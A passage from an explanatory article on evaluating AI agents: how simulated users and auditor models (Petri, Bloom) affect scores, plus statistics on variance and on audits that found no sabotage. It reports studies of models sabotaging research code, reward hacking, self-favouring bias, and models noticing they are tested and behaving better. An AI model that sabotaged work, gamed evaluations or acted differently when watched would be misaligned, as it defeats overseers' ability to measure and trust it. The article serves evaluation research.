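The agent also succeeded more often with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A test with one simulated user produces a single success rate, so it cannot show such a difference. A simulated user can match the average customer and still fail to represent many kinds of customer, so *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares whole distributions of behaviour.

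The participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues also judged whether their own task had succeeded. They rated 70.6% of the runs that failed the automatic check as successes, and 33% of the runs that passed it as failures or only partial successes. Both judgments have limits. A customer can't see the database and may leave satisfied after the agent has changed the wrong order. The check gives only a pass or fail, which doesn't distinguish a completed task from a request that the agent was right to refuse.

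### How much of a score comes from the tester

Seshadri and colleagues also kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the user. They ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each user model.

| Model playing the user | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |
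| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |

These figures are enough for a rough split of the variance. The squared standard deviations average 7.0, which is the variance between runs with the same user model. The variance of the four success rates is 16.4. Some of that would arise even if the four models were interchangeable, because each rate is an average of only $r = 3$ runs. Subtracting this part gives the variance due to the choice of user model:

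$$\sigma^2_{\text{tester}} = s^2_{\text{rates}} - \frac{s^2_{\text{runs}}}{r} = 16.4 - \frac{7.0}{3} \approx 14.1.$$

If a team runs the benchmark once with one user model, the choice of model accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the score (14.1 out of 21.1). This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only four models. By this estimate, averaging twelve runs with one user model leaves a standard deviation of 3.8 points, while averaging three runs with each of four models costs about the same and reduces it to 2.0.

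A user model that raises every agent's score by eight points doesn't affect comparisons between agents. Comparisons become unreliable when the effect differs between agents. In a hypothetical case, agent A scores 70% with one user model and 78% with another, while agent B scores 74% and 72%. Agent B ranks first with the first user model, but agent A ranks first with the second. Detecting such a reversal requires running every agent with every user model, and Seshadri and colleagues tested only one agent.

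The remaining variance of 7.0 comes from the random choices of both the agent and the user. To separate them, a tester can save a conversation just before the agent replies, let the agent reply many times, and continue the conversation several times from each reply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the replies lead to success 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The overall rate is 60%, so the variance of a single outcome is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Each rate is 0.3 from the average, so the choice of reply accounts for $0.3^2 = 0.09$ of that variance, or 38%. The tester can then repeat this at one of the user's messages and compare the two shares.

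### One audit with Petri

A simulated user has a task that the agent should complete. An auditor is a language model that sets up situations in which the system under test might misbehave, for example by deceiving somebody or encouraging a harmful plan. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI developer controls the tool.

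Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the guide to the third version, follows one audit through:

1. A person writes a short instruction, called a seed. The one in the example asks the auditor to play somebody who is at the start of a manic episode without realising it, and to see whether the system under test supports this person's irrational plans.
2. The auditor reads the seed and invents the rest. It writes the standing instructions for the system under test, describes any tools the scenario needs, and sends a first message, in which the user wants to empty a savings account that night and drive to Nevada.
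3. The system under test receives those instructions, tools and messages, but not the seed or the auditor's plan.
4. The auditor reads the reply and decides what comes next. It can send another message, make up the result of a tool call, or return to an earlier point and continue differently. After a return, the auditor still has its record of the abandoned branch and the system under test does not.
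5. The audit ends when the auditor stops it or reaches the limit, which is 30 turns by default.
6. A third model, the judge, reads the whole transcript. It gives a score from 1 to 10 for each behaviour on a list, with reasons that point to particular messages.

The two kinds of test differ most in how much a person has fixed beforehand.

| | Simulated user (τ²-bench) | Auditor (Petri) |
|---|---|---|
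| Fixed before the run | scenario, tools, starting state, success check | seed instruction, list of behaviours to score |
| Only the tester has | the customer's scenario and phone | the seed and any abandoned branches |
| Chooses the next message | user model, limited by the phone's state | auditor model |
| Produces tool results | a program | usually the auditor model |
| Judges the run | a program | judge model |

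Petri is a search for failures because its auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation. Like adversarial traffic, it can show that a failure is possible but not how often ordinary users would encounter it.

### Measuring how often a behaviour occurs

Anthropic built a companion tool, Bloom, to estimate how often a model shows a given behaviour. It works in four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). A model first analyses a written description of the behaviour, then generates scenarios that might elicit it. An auditor plays through each scenario without going back to earlier points, and a judge scores the transcripts. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Petri's auditor runs the scenarios and its judge scores them.

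That share depends on the auditor as well as on the system under test. Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly, for example to grow steadily more cheerful during a conversation. They had four auditors run the same scenarios with the altered and the unaltered model. In the cheerfulness test, the average scores of the altered and unaltered models differed by about 6 points with the other auditors, but by only 1 point with GPT-5. A team using GPT-5 alone might have concluded that the model had hardly changed.

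Rankings can also change with how much reasoning the auditor does. Gupta and colleagues varied this while comparing four Claude models on how far they favour themselves when they have to judge neutrally. Agreement between the resulting rankings was only 0.38 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias under nearly every setting, so that finding is more reliable than the order of the other three.

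Because the judge is a model, testers also have to check its scores. On 40 transcripts that the researchers had scored by hand, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their scores. They had refined the judge's instructions using mistakes made by that model and one other, which probably inflated the correlation. When judges scored the same transcripts five times, Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied a good deal.

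Repeating one stage at a time shows where variation in scores comes from. Scoring the same transcript again measures variation from the judge alone. Playing the same scenario again adds variation from the conversation, and having the tool invent new scenarios from the same description adds variation from the choice of scenario. When Gupta and colleagues played 50 scenarios five times each, scores varied most in scenarios with middling averages, which they describe as able to tip either way. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a scenario can only average close to 1 or 10 if nearly all its scores are close to that value.

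### What a set of seeds covers

According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool comes with more than 170 seeds and 38 behaviours to score. People write the seeds by hand and add more as they think of new situations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) alone added 70. A full run therefore covers a different set of seeds in each version, and it doesn't measure what share of possible misbehaviour those seeds represent.

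A seed also describes only what should happen, so the tester has to read the transcript to find out what actually happened, as with the freight train's planned journeys. If a seed is about sabotage, for example, the tester has to check that the system under test had an opportunity to sabotage something. Petri's judge therefore also scores the audit itself, including whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario, whether the conversation got stuck in a loop, and how plausible it looked. Meridian Labs advises checking these scores before relying on the judge's other scores. The banking user's rules need the same check, because the user mentions the jacket pocket only if the agent has frozen all three cards.

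Ordinary code coverage does apply to an agent's harness, the conventional software around the language model that carries out tool calls and enforces permissions. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how well developers test the harness in ten popular open-source agents. In the code that depends on the model's output, the developers' own tests executed 44% of the lines on average (range 5% to 93%) and caught 34% of planted errors. Tests that the researchers generated for this code uncovered 88 previously unknown bugs. A conversation with a simulated user might run the same code, but the benchmark's score doesn't show which lines were executed.

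### An audit that finds nothing

*Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports 160 audits that gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chances to sabotage research code. None showed clear sabotage. The audits covered 16 scenarios, each run five times with ordinary Petri and five times with a blueprint, a detailed plan that fixed the files, tools and user's personality in advance.

If the 160 audits were independent samples of one kind of situation, a true sabotage rate above 1.9% would have produced at least one case of sabotage with 95% probability. But repeats of one scenario resemble each other. If the model always sabotaged in certain scenarios and never in others, the evidence would consist of only 16 scenarios, and as many as 17% of such scenarios could be dangerous. If it sabotaged in just one of the 16 scenarios, and in 5% of runs there, ten audits of that scenario would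 miss it 60% of the time.

These limits also assume that the process catches every case. Models sorted the transcripts before any person read them, so they may have discarded a real case. If the whole process catches only half of all cases, the 1.9% limit rises to 3.7%. Planted behaviour can measure the share of cases caught, just as planted errors do for ordinary tests. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the unaltered one for nine of ten odd behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model already did about as much. But models instructed to act oddly may be easier to catch than a model that misbehaves rarely.

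The system under test may also recognise the test and behave better than usual. Gemini's written reasoning included a remark that its environment might be fake in three of the ordinary Petri audits and none of the blueprint audits, but the numbers are too small to show that the blueprints made the difference. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, so in that case the lower realism had not distorted it. An add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* goes further and runs the model inside the same software that real users have, with the same tools.

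Auditors can also produce false alarms. In the ordinary Petri audits that looked suspicious, the auditor had often nudged the model towards sabotage. The score then attributes the tester's behaviour to the system under test, as it does when a simulated customer asks for the wrong item.

### When the tester is withdrawn

Most simulated users and auditors are hosted models, which run on their developer's computers, so the developer can change them or switch them off. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5 because the original τ-bench paper had used it, but Anthropic retired it in October 2025. Nobody outside the company can now rerun a test that relied on it. Developers can also change what a model permits, and one of the Petri auditor's functions is now off by default because many leading models no longer support it.

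Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to publish Bloom results with the full configuration. This is necessary, but the configuration only identifies the auditor model, and repeats can differ even while that model is still available. In ordinary Petri audits, the auditor invents the files, the user and sometimes the task each time, and the blueprint study likens five repeats to five different audits on a shared topic. With blueprints, the files were nearly the same in every repeat, and the runs diverged mainly when the system under test made different choices.

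If the auditor is no longer available, another team can still read the saved transcripts, or score them again with a new judge, to check whether the behaviour occurred. Meridian Labs has also added a cache to Petri that stores the replies of all the models. As with any saved trace, the cached messages no longer fit once a new version of the system under test replies differently, and the test then needs a live auditor.

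A team that wants to compare next year's agent with this year's therefore needs a tester that will still exist. It can choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. For customer-service tests, such a tester need not be less realistic. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, was the simulated user most similar to people. It scored 76.0 and the best hosted model scored 74.7, a difference within the margin of error. A team that uses a hosted model can instead run it and its replacement on the same agents before the hosted model disappears, and measure the shift using the variance calculation above.
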